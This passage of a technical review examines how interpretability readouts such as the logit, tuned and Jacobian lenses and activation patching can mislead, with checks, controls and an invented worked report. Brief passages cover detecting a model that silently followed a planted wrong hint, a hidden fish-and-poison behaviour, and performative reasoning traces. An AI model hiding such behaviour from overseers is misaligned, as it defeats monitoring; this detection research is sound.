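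Bayazit and colleagues also compared ten training snapshots each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, taken between 210 billion and about 4 trillion tokens. In OLMo-2, dominance measured by the geometric probe was high from the first snapshot, while dominance in the decoded continuations settled over the first 20–30% of training. In Apertus, both measures changed sharply between 20% and 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9.

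Agreement between the geometry and decoding readouts stayed low throughout training in both models, especially in Apertus. Both readouts reached high dominance in Apertus's late layers, so uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The two readouts probably reflect different information.

### Why the readouts lean in different directions

Adding a third coordinate to the flower example can produce the same disagreement. This coordinate is 1 when the text is Chinese and 0 when it is English, and W_U ignores it. When the next word in a Chinese text should be the word for "flower", the hidden state at a middle layer is (10, 0, 1). Later layers use the third coordinate to add 5 to the second.

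| Readout | How it uses the hidden state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies W_U to the first two coordinates | "flower", 95% |
| Tuned lens | Uses the third coordinate to add 5 to the second | 花, 96% |
| Geometric probe | Compares the third coordinate with its usual values in each language | Chinese, nearly 100% |

All three readouts are accurate about some part of this state. It contains a concept close to an English word, enough information to predict a Chinese word, and a clear sign that the text is Chinese.

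The logit lens is biased towards English because it assumes that directions mean the same thing at every layer, and concepts in an English-dominated model may lie nearest to English words. The method used for ordinary text could strengthen this bias. If each decoded word is added to the text used for the next prediction, one English word at the start makes further English words more likely. Bayazit and colleagues also note that the raw lens's output was hard to interpret in some models, and the language-identification program still had to assign it a language.

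The tuned lens has the opposite problem. It is trained to match the model's final output, which is usually French when the text is French. It can therefore reduce its loss by turning any sign of French in the hidden state into French words, even if the state also contains signs of English. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason, warning that its training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. The tuned lens also tends to skip intermediate steps in other tasks, so finding no English with it is weak evidence against an English pivot.

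The geometric probe also favours the language of the text because researchers fit it by labelling every hidden state from a French passage as French, whatever the model does with the passage. Even if a middle layer translated the passage into English, a small remaining trace of French could determine the result. Suppose one coordinate is usually 1 for French and 0 for English, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. A value of 1 then favours French by a factor of e⁵⁰, even if this coordinate has no effect on any logit.

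The trace could also come from the script or from how the tokenizer splits words. Bayazit and colleagues raise this concern and point out that the probe behaved consistently across exam subjects. That consistency makes it less likely that the probe was responding to topics, but it doesn't rule out script or tokenization, which stay the same whether a French question is about science or the arts.

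### Evidence that does not rest on decoding

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In the first run, Llama-2-7B translated a word such as "book" from German into Italian, and in the second, a word such as "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the second run, one layer at a time, and recorded the answer for 200 pairs of prompts.

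| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| About 16 onwards | "Book" in Italian |

From layer 12, the copied state changed the output language but not the concept. From about four layers later, it changed the concept too. The model's own later layers process the copied state and produce the answer, so the experiment doesn't apply W_U early.

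The order of these changes counts against the simplest pivot story. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens starts to show English around the middle. By then, the hidden state already determines that the answer should be in Italian or Chinese. The model could still form an English word on the way, but the output language isn't decided only in the final layers.

Dumas and colleagues then averaged the hidden states for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages, none of them English. They copied the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt at the position of the word to translate. This made the correct Chinese word more likely than copying a state from a single prompt did. If each language had its own representation of the concept, the average should have been a confusing mixture. The same improvement appeared in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama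 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over different example words within a single language pair did not produce it.

This is good evidence that languages share representations of simple concepts, but not that the shared representation is neutral between languages. If the model first converted every word into an English representation, all five states would contain that representation, and averaging them would work just as well. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) provides evidence that languages share representations of grammar too. Removing only the features that several languages had in common reduced the accuracy of classifiers of grammatical properties to near chance across languages.

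Schut and colleagues provide some evidence for an English bias that doesn't depend on decoding. They made a model write about a topic in a chosen language by adding steering vectors to its hidden states. Topic vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language. They argue that if concepts were completely language-neutral, every language should work equally well. But the English vectors could also be better estimates of the same concept, since the models have seen more English and split English words into fewer tokens.

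More recent patching work found that English can be set as the output language at an earlier layer than some other languages. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied hidden states between translation prompts in Gemma-3-4B. When the donor prompt asked for English, copying its state at layer 15 or 16 often switched the output to English, even if the donor prompt contained a different sentence. Content began to transfer at layer 17. In a reading test, a state copied from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a state from a different question never gave much more than the 25% expected from guessing. Most switches to other languages appeared only at layers 22 to 24 and affected fewer outputs. The same order appeared in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

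Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as a default English signal. However, the donor prompts specified English, which could have caused the switch, so it doesn't show that the model passes through English when the prompt doesn't specify it. Dumas and colleagues' result also shows that Llama-2 can set Italian as the output language before the concept appears.

Information about the target language can also be present long before the logit-lens output switches to that language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a small set of features in the final layers encodes language identity originating in the early layers. Changing these features could suppress one language and substitute another. A middle layer that decodes to English may therefore already contain the information needed to answer in French.

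### What depends on the readout

Some results hold for both decoding and geometry. The way language signals change with depth varies between models but depends little on the topic of the text. Most changes during training happen in the late layers. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, causes no consistent shift towards English. Patching experiments also show that a model can change the output language separately from the concept.

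The amount of English in the middle layers and the depth at which languages seem to mix depend much more on the readout. A study that finds "flower" with the logit lens can report that the English word is decodable there. *The Latin Substrate* likewise treats its own logit-lens results as a sign of what can be decoded rather than direct causal evidence. Saying that the model translates into English requires evidence that later layers use an English word.

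No ground truth exists for the language of a hidden state, so Bayazit and colleagues say that their work "cannot adjudicate which (if any) best reflects internal computation". They also tested only one kind of geometric probe and did no patching, so the agreement between the tuned lens and the geometric probe doesn't show that the raw lens is wrong. There are also reasons to expect both methods to favour the language of the text.

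The most literal version of the pivot hypothesis, in which the model keeps only the English word, can be tested without a probe. The French words "banque" (a financial bank) and "berge" (a river bank) can both become "bank" in English, but Chinese has different words for them. Such a model would confuse the two when translating from French into Chinese. Correct translations would rule out this version, though the model could still use concepts that lie close to English.

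## Checks that need only the readout

The disputes about common words and about English both depend on whether a word in the heatmap came from the model or from the readout. Six checks can partly settle this without changing anything inside the model. They work best in the order below, because an early failure can make the later results meaningless.

### 1. Match the last layer to the model's own output

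The first step is to apply the readout to the last hidden state and compare the result with the model's output logits. The two should agree for every token, apart from rounding. *Semantic Gravity Wells* applies the final normalisation once and makes this comparison for every prompt.

Researchers should decide in advance how much rounding error to accept. *Surrogate Fidelity* uses a shortcut to calculate the logit difference between two answers. In a 24-layer Qwen model, the shortcut differed from the full calculation by at most 0.096, within the tolerance of 0.24, or five rounding steps in the 16-bit number format. A tolerance of 0.24 would have caught the worst errors in Okada and colleagues' tests, where normalising the last layer twice caused errors of up to 0.59.

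Comparing only the top token is too lenient, because a readout can pass this check and still give the wrong probabilities. For example, some models apply a soft cap, such as 30 × tanh(logit/30), to their logits before the softmax. This turns logits of 40 and 35 into 26.1 and 24.7. If these are the only two tokens, the top token stays the same, but its probability falls from 99% to 80%. A readout that leaves out the cap would still give 99%.

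A fitted lens should also give exactly the same logits as the logit lens when its matrix is set to the identity and any constants are set to zero. In the GPT-2 replication of the Jacobian lens, the difference was zero. The computed effects of nudging the hidden states also matched the measured effects to within one part in a million. The lens still did worse than the logit lens, so correct code doesn't guarantee an informative lens.

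This check covers only the layer that W_U was trained to read. Layer 10 could still store the same information in another format.

### 2. Decode vectors that know nothing about the prompt

The next step is to apply the complete readout, including any fitted constants, to three kinds of input:

- a vector of zeros, which shows what the readout's constants produce
- the average hidden state at each layer, taken over many texts
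- hidden states from unrelated prompts, at the same layer and a comparable position.

If a token in the heatmap also appears in the readouts for unrelated prompts, its presence is not evidence about this prompt. For example, "capital" might be in the top ten at layer 12 for a question about Japan, but also for 38 of 40 prompts about cooking and football. In that case, "capital" should appear in grey on the plot.

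A reader raised this concern about GPT-2's offset in a comment on *a global workspace in language models*, Anthropic's blog post about the Jacobian lens. The reader found that subtracting the offset's scores moved the top tokens towards rarer and more specific words. After the subtraction, the words that the lens showed fell below the median frequency in GPT-2 Small, but not in GPT-2 Large. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the offset matters much less in the larger models.

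In the GPT-2 replication, subtracting these scores raised the Jacobian lens's median rank for the next token at layer 0 from 2,759 to 40,992. A random ordering of the vocabulary would give about 25,000, so without these scores the lens was worse than chance at that layer.

Unrelated prompts should end in the same token as the prompt under study. Chat prompts often end in a fixed marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the bottom row at that position depends only on the marker. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that, for this reason, all five of its open models started with a substantial preference for one answer. It recommends treating layer 0 as a baseline for each tokenizer.

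If a token disappears for all of these inputs, it depends on the prompt, but perhaps on only one word of it. For example, "Lincoln" may appear after any mention of "Abraham", whatever the question is.

### 3. Choose the words first and add controls

Anyone who searches a large heatmap for a meaningful word will probably find one. Take 48 layers and 20 positions, which make 960 cells, and a list of 20 words that would each support the researcher's story. If every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 were equally likely to reach the top ten, the expected number of hits by luck would be

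960 × 20 × 10/50,000 = 3.84

If the cells were independent, the chance of at least one hit would be about 98%, but neighbouring layers usually show similar tokens. In the extreme case where each position has the same top ten at all 48 layers, the expected number of hits is still 3.84, but the chance of any hit is only about 8%. A single chance match would then fill a column of 48 cells, so a long vertical streak should count as one event.

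Choosing one word and one position in advance lowers the expected number to 0.0096.

Common words appear far more often than this calculation suggests. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) gave five models 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections. In every pairing of model and collection, at least one token was in the final top ten for more than 10,000 passages, or over 20% of them. The rate would be 0.02% if all tokens were equally likely. At 20%, such a token would appear in 192 of the 960 cells. These figures describe final outputs, so a researcher still has to measure the rate at earlier layers.

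**Token directions of different lengths** cause a similar problem. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* suggests that English tokens may have longer directions in W_U than their translations. Their logits would then vary more, so they would appear in top-ten lists more often. If logits follow a bell curve centred on zero, a token with a direction of typical length has to be 3.54 standard deviations above average to reach the top ten of 50,000. A token whose direction is 1.5 times as long reaches the same logit at 2.36 of its own standard deviations, so it gets there about 45 times as often.

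Control words should therefore match the tracked words in frequency and in the length of their directions. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also matches the number of characters, token type, and whether the token begins with a space. It uses these controls to test whether the rows of W_U encode categories such as animals. When it compares two possible answers, it keeps only pairs whose directions differ in length by a factor of at most about 1.65.

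The frequencies should come from text similar to the prompts. Nielsen and colleagues compared how often common predictions reached Pythia's top ten on a mixed collection of text with how frequent those tokens were. The correlation was 0.71 using token frequencies from the same collection, but only 0.25 using frequencies from a collection of books.

**Shuffling the words between prompts** gives a baseline without any assumptions about frequency. If the expected words are "Tokyo" for one prompt and "Paris" for another, the researcher also counts how often "Paris" appears for the first and "Tokyo" for the second. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which tries to identify words from brain recordings, shuffles its predictions ten times and reports only the gain over the shuffled score, because common words would otherwise look like successes. It also calculates separate baselines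 for rare, medium and frequent words, and another that shuffles only within one recording session. A lens study can likewise shuffle only within one type of question, so that the format can't explain the gain.

*Surrogate Fidelity* shows why one control may not be enough. It uses the logit lens at each layer to measure how similarly two models respond when a sentence is deleted from the prompt. When it replaced the real answers with 256 pairs of random words, such as "fun" and "new", this agreement fell with depth. But when it used random directions that don't correspond to words, agreement rose in the late layers and ended at about 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the real answers. The second control suggests that about a quarter of the final agreement is unrelated to the answers.

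**Choosing the word list on separate prompts** helps avoid fitting it to the results. Another reader of Anthropic's blog post used the Jacobian lens to detect when Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a planted hint to a wrong answer. The reader selected telltale words using two phrasings of the hint and tested them on three others, with 282 examples. The lens did not beat a simple word count on the model's written answer. A lens can therefore show relevant words without adding information beyond what is already in the text.

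If the tracked word never appears, the researcher needs to test the lens on a case where the word should appear. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found no words related to a hidden behaviour about fish and poison in one vector. It then applied the lens to another vector that had to contain this information, and ten related tokens appeared among the top 100 at layer 32. The lens could evidently detect the concept at that layer, which makes the blank result there more meaningful, but it may still miss the concept at layer 16. The study also counts matches inside longer tokens, so "selfish" would count as "fish", and its controls need to use the same rule.

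Even a word that scores higher than its controls may just be related to the topic. A prompt about Japan could raise the score of "Tokyo" whether or not answering it requires the capital. Including "Osaka" or "sushi" among the controls would help separate these possibilities.

### 4. Repeat with other readouts and report a range

The researcher should then redraw the plot with and without the gain and offset of the final normalisation, since both can change the ranking, and with at least one fitted lens. They should report the layer at which a word appears as a range. In the earlier spider example, the first related word would appear between layer 21 (Jacobian lens) and layer 27 (logit lens).

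A wide range means the plot can't show precisely at which layer the event happens. It's more worrying if two words change order or one disappears, because then the steps you infer, or their order, depend on the readout. The variants aren't equally trustworthy. Leaving out the gain of a model that has one only tests sensitivity, and a tuned lens may hide intermediate steps.

#### Why agreement between lenses is weak evidence

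The logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens all end with the same final normalisation and W_U. If "the" has an unusually long vector in W_U or gets a high score from the offset, all three lenses can be biased toward it.

Changing W_U alone can change which token the readout favours, as He and colleagues showed with Pythia-1B. They took the model's last hidden state for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" early in training, at step 1,000. The readout favoured "is" with the W_U from that step, but the correct "are" with the W_U from the end of training.

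At step 1,000, the logit lens and a well-trained tuned lens would both give "is" at the last layer, matching the model's output. But it could be wrong to conclude that the model had not encoded the plural, because He and colleagues' linear probes could recover whether the subject was singular or plural before the distinction appeared in the logits from the model's own W_U.

A probe is a more independent check because it doesn't use W_U, but it can learn the answer from superficial clues. He et al. therefore compare their probes with probes on an untrained model, on the prompt's tokens alone, and on random numbers.

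If the logit lens and a tuned lens with a substantially different matrix give the same result, that result is less likely to come from drift. Researchers should report how far the tuned lens's matrix is from the identity, because a lens that barely changed during training will agree with the logit lens whether or not there is drift.

#### Two studies that compared readouts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to study whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning states it. They counted the answer as settled when its probability exceeded 0.3, then checked at each reasoning step whether the lens and the text agreed on whether the model had reached it.

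In the first of five validations, the lens matched the model's output token more than 99% of the time at the last layer. The next three concern the agreement score. It was higher when the model answered correctly, reached 0.914 for Llama 3.1 8B on a logic test with clear steps, and varied from 0.044 to 0.916 across models and tasks.

A high score is weak evidence that the lens works. If the answer appears only in the last step of a ten-step text, a lens that never detects the answer still matches the text on nine steps and scores 0.9.

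The fifth validation used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into another run of the model, where a prompt gets the model to put the state's content into words. The later layers help decode the state, so Patchscopes doesn't require W_U to read a middle layer directly. Across 8,864 reasoning steps, Patchscopes and the logit lens agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the last layer. In every disagreement at middle layers, only Patchscopes found the answer.

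Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative. But the same figures could come from a lens that never finds the answer. The table shows two invented sets of 1,000 steps:

| | Useless lens | Useful lens |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods find the answer | 0 | 400 |
| Neither finds it | 756 | 356 |
| Only Patchscopes finds it | 244 | 244 |
| Only the lens finds it | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement | 75.6% | 75.6% |

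The validation doesn't report how often each method found the answer, so readers can't distinguish these cases. The first is a real possibility at middle layers, where the study often found low answer probabilities. The steps that only Patchscopes flagged are also ambiguous, because the lens may have missed the answer or the later layers may have computed it during the extra run.

Li and colleagues also compared the logit lens with a tuned lens in four combinations of model and task, and the two agreed on at least 99.2% of classifications. This agreement isn't enough to support their conclusion that the logit lens doesn't introduce a systematic bias. Both lenses use the same W_U, and they would agree almost perfectly if both nearly always gave "not settled". The tuned lens was also fitted on only 30 examples, so its matrices may have stayed close to their initial values.

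*Surrogate Fidelity* trained tuned lenses on true-or-false questions and tested them on 100 other prompts. Its curves of agreement between models changed little with these lenses, but the paper calls the result exploratory because it used one random seed and only some of the layers.

The result may also be specific to the study's measure, which is correlation across prompts. If a lens adds the same amount to every prompt's log-odds, the correlation stays the same, but the top token could change in most cells of a heatmap. A study that shows tokens therefore has to compare the tokens themselves.

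### 5. Count the different top tokens

A single heatmap can't show whether a readout gives the same words for every prompt. Researchers should count how many different tokens rank first at each layer across a large set of prompts, and how often the most common one does, then compare these counts with those for the final output. If 200 prompts produce 120 different top tokens at the last layer but only six at layer 15, the prompt probably has little influence on the top token at layer 15.

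In the GPT-2 replication, this check overturned the apparent success of the Jacobian lens that kept only its largest 1% of entries. That lens had won at 7 of 11 layers, judged by the median rank of the model's next token, but the only tokens it ever ranked first were nine filler tokens. The entries it kept came from two of GPT-2's three known outlier coordinates, and the lens mostly favoured common tokens.

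A readout can achieve a good median rank without using any information about the text. In Gupta and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the 100 most common tokens made up less than half of the text and the 1,000 most common made up more than half. A readout that always listed the vocabulary in order of frequency would therefore give the actual next token a median rank between 100 and 1,000. Any comparison of lenses by rank should include this fixed list as a baseline.

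Repeated common tokens are sometimes correct predictions. Nielsen and colleagues call a token a hub if it reaches the top ten for at least 100 of their 50,000 passages. On the mixed text collection, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it wasn't. This is another reason to compare each layer with the final output instead of setting a fixed minimum.

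A large number of different tokens doesn't show that they mean anything either. A noisy readout can produce a new fragment for every prompt.

### 6. Repeat over many prompts and a second model

A striking heatmap may be one of many the researcher looked at, so the main result should be a number, such as the share of prompts for which the expected word scores higher than its control. That number should be calculated over prompts the researcher did not use to choose the words or layers.

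That number needs a confidence interval that treats each prompt as one unit. Reading 200 prompts at 16 layers each gives 3,200 cells, but cells from the same prompt tend to rise and fall together. If they always agree, treating them as independent makes the interval four times too narrow. *Surrogate Fidelity* avoids this by resampling the prompts with replacement 1,000 times, keeping all the measurements from each sampled prompt, and recalculating the result each time. The interval is the middle 95% of those results.

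The decoding method DoLa shows why a second model is needed. It compares the model's final probabilities with a logit-lens reading of an earlier layer, and favours the tokens whose probability has grown the most. It is based on the idea that factual knowledge emerges gradually over the layers. The original study reported results only for the first generation of Llama models.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried DoLa on ten models from seven families. One of their measures was the share of probability that a model gave to true answers on a test of common misconceptions:

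| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Of the other five models, four changed by at most 0.01 and one got worse. Pythia's gain didn't carry over to a second test, where its accuracy fell from 51% to 48%.

Da Silva and colleagues then used the logit lens to look for an explanation. The layerwise patterns differed between models, and the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers often stayed low before spiking at the same layer. An earlier layer would then contain little information that DoLa could use. Their curves show probabilities, so log-odds might reveal an earlier separation between the answers. The benchmark results don't depend on whether the curves show probabilities or log-odds, and they show that a pattern found in one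 model family can't be assumed to hold in another.

A narrow interval covers only the variation between prompts, not errors that the readout produces every time. Two models with similar vocabularies and training data may have the same artefact. A repeated result also doesn't show that the model uses a word because, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

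### An example report

Suppose a 48-layer model receives this 20-token prompt: "Question: In which country is the city where Mozart was born? Answer with one word. Answer:". At the last position, the logit lens shows "Salzburg" in the top ten from layer 24 and "Austria" in first place from layer 33. A draft paper concludes that the model first finds the city and then the country. All the results in this report are invented.

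| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Readout | Logit lens with the final RMSNorm and its gain, applied after each layer's MLP. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and both names are single tokens. |
| 1. Last layer | The largest logit error over 200 prompts was 0.03. The tolerance, set beforehand, was 0.1. |
| 2. Other inputs | The average hidden state gives a newline, "the" and a comma at layers 0 to 9, so the plot greys out these rows. "Salzburg" never reaches the top ten for 50 unrelated questions with the same ending. |
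| 3. Controls | Using 50 separate questions, the researchers chose the last position and layers 20 to 35. In the 200 test questions, each about a different person, the correct birthplace reached the top ten 59% of the time. Another person's birthplace, matched for frequency and length of direction, did so 7% of the time. With all tokens equally likely, the rate would be 0.3%. |
| 4. Other readouts | "Salzburg" enters the top ten at layer 24 with the logit lens, 26 without the gain and 17 with the Jacobian lens. It never does with the tuned lens. "Austria" takes first place at layers 33, 34, 31 and 21 respectively. |
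| 5. Different top tokens | The 200 questions give 6 different top tokens at layer 5, 112 at layer 27 and 41 at the last layer. |
| 6. Repetition | The correct birthplace beat its control by 52 percentage points (95% interval 44 to 60). In a second model, the figures were 31% and 10%, a difference of 21 points (13 to 29). |

The draft's conclusion is too strong for these results. A better version would be: "In both models, the correct birthplace reaches the top ten more often than a matched control. For Mozart, 'Salzburg' first appears between layers 17 and 26 under three of four readouts, and 'Austria' reaches first place between layers 21 and 34. We have not tested whether the model uses the city to find the country."

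## Checks that intervene on the model

In the Mozart example, "Salzburg" reaches the top ten more often than a matched control, but the model might produce "Austria" without using "Salzburg". To test this, a researcher has to edit the hidden state during a run and check whether the answer changes.

### When a readable word has no effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a word that affects some tasks but not others. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages that never named the language they were in. For each passage, the language's name appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in four kinds of task. The researchers then exchanged its direction for that of another language at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage, with "French" in place of "Spanish":

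| Task | Original answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

A heatmap would show "Spanish" in all four tasks, but only the first two answers depended on that direction at those positions. For the other two, the model could still have identified the language from the passage, which the exchange did not change.

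A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Claude continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right column, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on the line breaks.

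### Removing a word's direction

An ablation removes the part of the hidden state that lies along a token's direction. For the logit lens, this direction is the token's row of W_U with the final gain included, and the tuned and Jacobian lenses multiply that row by the layer's matrix. The steps are:

1. Choose the word, the position and the layers on separate prompts.
2. Scale the direction to length 1, call it v, and replace the hidden state h with h − (h · v)v.
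3. Let the remaining layers run, then record the change in the answer's log-odds and the KL divergence between the old and new outputs.
4. Subtract random vectors of the same length as the removed part, and compare the effects.

The equal length in step 4 matters because a random direction usually captures very little of a hidden state, typically about 2% of its length when the state has 2,560 coordinates. If the part along "Salzburg" has 20%, removing it is an edit ten times as large and could do more damage for that reason alone. Removing directions for other cities is a stricter control because this tests whether the answer depends on Salzburg in particular.

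Setting the component of h along v to zero can also remove something that every prompt shares. Suppose h · v averages 20 over ordinary text and equals 23 for the Mozart question. Zeroing it subtracts 23 units, of which only 3 are specific to the question. Mean ablation sets the value to 20 instead, so it removes only those 3 units.

The effect of removing a concept's direction can depend on the layer and the task. Anthropic's researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked Claude either to name the country described or to name a different one. Across 63 such items, removing the concept's direction from early workspace layers (38 to 54 on a scale of 0 to 100) barely affected naming, but made Claude about five times as likely to give the concept it was supposed to avoid. Removing it from layers 75 to 92 made Claude less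 likely to say the word in both tasks. An equally large edit to another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect on avoidance. The word "France" can therefore have different functions in two rows of a heatmap.

### Directions that matter to the lens and to the model

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that most affect the tuned lens also affect the model. They define a direction's influence as the average KL divergence between the outputs before and after mean ablation. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on.

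They applied this to layer 18 of Pythia-410M, using 131,072 tokens to find the directions. They then removed each direction from the model's hidden states, at every position at once, and measured its influence on the final output. The rank correlation between the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model.

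The correlation is high, but some of it may come from how much the hidden states vary along each direction. Removing a direction along which they vary widely is a large edit, so it tends to change any output computed from them. Two readouts could therefore rank the directions similarly even if they use the hidden state differently. Dividing each influence by the average squared size of the edit would help separate this effect from real similarity between the readouts.

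Belrose and colleagues' second measure, stimulus-response alignment, compares how editing the hidden state changes the lens's output and the model's output. They took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia-160M and replaced the hidden state's values along them with values from another randomly chosen text. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response is the change in the model's. Both are measured relative to the average change, giving more weight to likely tokens. The alignment is the cosine similarity between the two.

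Suppose three tokens, "dog", "cat" and "car", are equally weighted. An edit changes the lens's values by (2, −1, −1) and the model's by (1, 1, −2), so the alignment is 3/6, or 0.5. If the model's values had changed by (1, −0.5, −0.5) instead, the alignment would be 1, because the size of the change doesn't affect it.

Alignment rose towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. However, each lens had its own set of ten directions, so the two were tested with different edits. Using the same edits for both would make the comparison easier to interpret.

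### The three lenses compared by ablation

Anthropic's researchers ran a more specific test on Claude, using prompts with a known intermediate concept. They removed the direction that each lens assigns to that concept and measured the KL divergence between the original and edited outputs. On multi-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. According to the description, the edit applied at the readout position, but according to the results caption, it applied at all positions, so anyone repeating the test should check the published code.

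The size of the edits could explain some of the difference. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the edit's length, so an edit 1.4 times as long would about double it. If hidden states have a larger component along the Jacobian lens's directions, removing that component changes the output more even if the model is no more sensitive to those directions. The Jacobian lens also has an advantage by design, since its directions are the ones that affect the output on average. The result is still informative, because a direction chosen for its effect on "spider" need not affect the model's answer about the number of legs.

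Anthropic's paper cites earlier work in which patching along logit-lens directions changed the answers to multi-hop questions, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they say that the logit and tuned lenses are largely useless for interventions. The Jacobian lens does not always work well for editing either. When Davide and Collovà used it to erase a false claim's direction in Minerva-7B, the quality of 3 of 25 answers fell. They conclude that the lens is more useful for reading than for intervening, but 18 of their 25 prompts framed the claim in the same way and their automatic scoring was unreliable.

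### Swapping one word for another

A swap tests a more specific prediction than an ablation. If the model uses "Salzburg" to find the country, replacing it with "Lyon" should change the output from "Austria" to "France". Random damage might make "Austria" less likely, but it would rarely produce "France".

The directions of two words usually overlap, so swapping them requires calculating how much of each the hidden state contains. Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state is (5.6, 0.8, 3). This state is 5 units of "spider" plus 1 unit of "ant", with 3 units of something else in the third coordinate. The dot product of the state with the "ant" direction would wrongly give 4 units of "ant". Exchanging the amounts gives 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", so the new state is (4, 4, 3), with the third coordinate unchanged.

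When Anthropic's researchers made this swap in a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the top token in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In all three models, swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

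The "ant" direction might partly encode "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers' own directions. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the later layers compute the answer from the concept. In the partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so this may not hold for other models.

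These swaps apply at all positions and over a range of layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which repeats the tests on models that reuse their layers, also edits every position in every chosen layer by default. A swap over 20 tokens and 15 layers therefore edits 300 cells. If it succeeds, it shows that the word matters somewhere in that block, but not in which cell. A researcher has to edit a single cell of the heatmap alone to support a claim about that cell.

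### Copying the state from before and after a shift

Suppose "Austria" becomes the top token in the logit lens at layer 33. As the earlier rotation example showed, a change of coordinates alone can cause such a shift. Activation patching can test for this without applying W_U to a middle layer.

The researcher runs the Mozart question and saves the hidden states at the last position after layers 30 and 33. They then ask the same question about Beethoven, who was born in Bonn, so the normal answer is "Germany". In one run they replace the state after layer 30 with the one saved there, and in another they do the same at layer 33. Each saved state has to go back in at its own layer because later layers may not be able to use a state in another layer's format.

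If both runs answer "Austria", the layer-30 state was enough to determine the answer. But that state may have contained only "Salzburg", with layers 31 to 33 computing the country from it. A third run can test this by replacing "Salzburg" with "Lyon" in the layer-30 state before copying it.

| What happens in layers 31 to 33 | Copy at layer 30 | Copy at layer 33 | Copy at layer 30 with "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
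| They change only the format of "Austria" | Austria | Austria | Austria |
| They work out the country from the city | Austria | Austria | France |
| They fetch the country from an earlier position | Germany | Austria | Germany |

In the last row, attention reads the earlier positions of the second prompt, which are still about Beethoven. The table assumes that the swap changes the city, so the researcher should confirm that the same swap changes the answer to "France" at some earlier layer. Otherwise, "Austria" in the final column might just mean that the swap failed. Copying a state from a question about another person born in Austria would be a useful second check, and should also give "Austria".

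Anthropic's researchers used patching to check the depths that the Jacobian lens showed for one sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, in Claude Opus 4.5. In the lens, 21 ranked first around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. To replace 21 with another value at a given layer, they subtracted the average state for problems with 21 and added the average for problems with the other value. This changed the final answer around layer 71, but not earlier or later. Replacing 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

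This agreement is good evidence for the lens because the edits didn't use its directions. If the state had already held 21 in some other format well before layer 71, replacing it at those earlier layers should also have worked. However, later layers could have recalculated 21 from the original numbers and overridden an early edit.

### Sentiment answers in multiple-choice questions

Gupta and colleagues used patching to support another claim based on the tuned lens. They propose that a model answering a question with fixed options first collects the valid options and then chooses among them. Each prompt contained four worked examples. They copied the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question, with options "positive" and "negative", into the same layer on a general-knowledge question with options A to D.

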